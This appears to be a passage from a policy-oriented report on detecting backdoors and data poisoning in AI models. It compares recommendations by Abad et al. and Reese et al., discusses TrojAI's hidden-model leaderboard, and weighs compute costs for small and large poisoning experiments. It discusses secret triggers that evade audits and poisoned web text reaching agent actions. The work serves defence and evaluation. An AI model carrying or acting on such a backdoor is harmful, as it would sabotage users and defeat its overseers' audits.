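Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". The safeguards in its summary are internal monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals. The audits are probably better at finding a broad tendency to misbehave than a response to one secret trigger. The company seems to agree, since NDTV (2026) quoted it as expecting backdoors from intentional data poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch". An audit that finds nothing should therefore lower the estimated chance of a general problem more than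 that of a backdoor.

### Advice for testers and advice for users

Abad et al. and Reese et al. both end with recommendations, but for different readers. Abad et al. mainly address the researchers who produce the evidence. They make 11 recommendations, several of which respond to gaps in the papers they surveyed. About 80% of those papers came with source code, and Abad et al. want every paper to include it. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and only nine measured how well the attack hides. Abad et al. also ask for varied datasets and networks, simple attacks as well as adaptive ones, repeated runs, and results on models without a backdoor.

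Reese and his co-authors write for organisations that must decide whether to use a model without waiting for better evidence. They recommend that a dedicated red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) or a certification body test models before critical use. They also recommend several layers of protection, including careful choice of data, checks on a model's origin, filtering while it runs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring.

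Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of defences work on a finished model and fewer than 5% work before training, and they want more research on the earlier stages. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get models from others and never see the training data. A laboratory that does its own pretraining can inspect the data and change the training, so it should follow Abad's advice. A ministry that downloads open weights can't do either, so it needs the kind of tools TrojAI developed.

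Abad and his co-authors propose a public list of verified baseline results, so that researchers don't have to repeat old experiments. TrojAI also had a public leaderboard, but kept its test models hidden. Hidden models matter more when an official decision depends on the score, because developers can tune a detector to a public test set. A certification body could require developers to publish their detector's code and still test it on hidden models.

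Neither set of advice is enough alone. A researcher could follow all 11 of Abad's recommendations on image classifiers and still learn nothing about whether a backdoor survives post-training. An organisation could adopt every layer on Reese's list without knowing how much protection each one gives, and a single well-made backdoor might get past several of them. A certification body would partly fill this gap by publishing how often each detector catches backdoors made by a team that has studied it.

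### Many small tests or a few large ones?

One reason to fund small benchmarks is that they need little computing power. Researchers can train a CIFAR-10 classifier quickly enough to test thousands of combinations of attack and defence, and to repeat the tests when results vary by chance. A student with one graphics processor can take part, which is especially useful for developing adaptive attacks, because finding a weakness often takes many people with different ideas.

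Even image benchmarks can require a lot of computing, though. Abad and colleagues used up a full year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, including preparation and failed attempts. Some ImageNet-1K runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Abad and colleagues also argue that unclear guidelines lead researchers to run redundant experiments. The money spent on those experiments could go to larger tests.

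Fewer and larger tests can answer questions that classifiers can't, such as whether poisoned web text can reach an agent's actions. The difficulty is how fast the cost grows. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at about six operations per parameter per token:

Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If training tokens increase in proportion to parameters, as they did in the gibberish experiments, the cost of pretraining rises with the square of the model's size. Pretraining one model with 13 billion parameters then costs about as much as pretraining 470 models with 600 million.

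By the same arithmetic, adding one run each at 600 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters to a single run at 13 billion raises the total compute by only about a third. Without the smaller runs, the large result can't show a trend. The result of a single large run could also be due to chance, since Hu and colleagues' agents varied widely between random seeds.

New funding would be most useful for pretraining experiments that cover several model sizes, repeat at least the smaller runs, and continue through post-training. Small classifier benchmarks are still worth funding because they are a cheap way to develop attacks and reject weak defences, but another leaderboard of fixed attacks on CIFAR-10 would add little to a threat assessment for foundation models.

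The strongest objection to large tests is that few outsiders could check them. Funders can reduce this problem by requiring researchers to release clearly labelled poisoned models with harmless planted behaviours, along with clean models trained the same way. Outsiders could then test detectors and repairs without paying for pretraining. TrojAI released many of its models for this purpose, and Reese and colleagues report that researchers around the world used them, though fewer took part than the programme had hoped. Funders may also need to pay outside teams to attack the released models.
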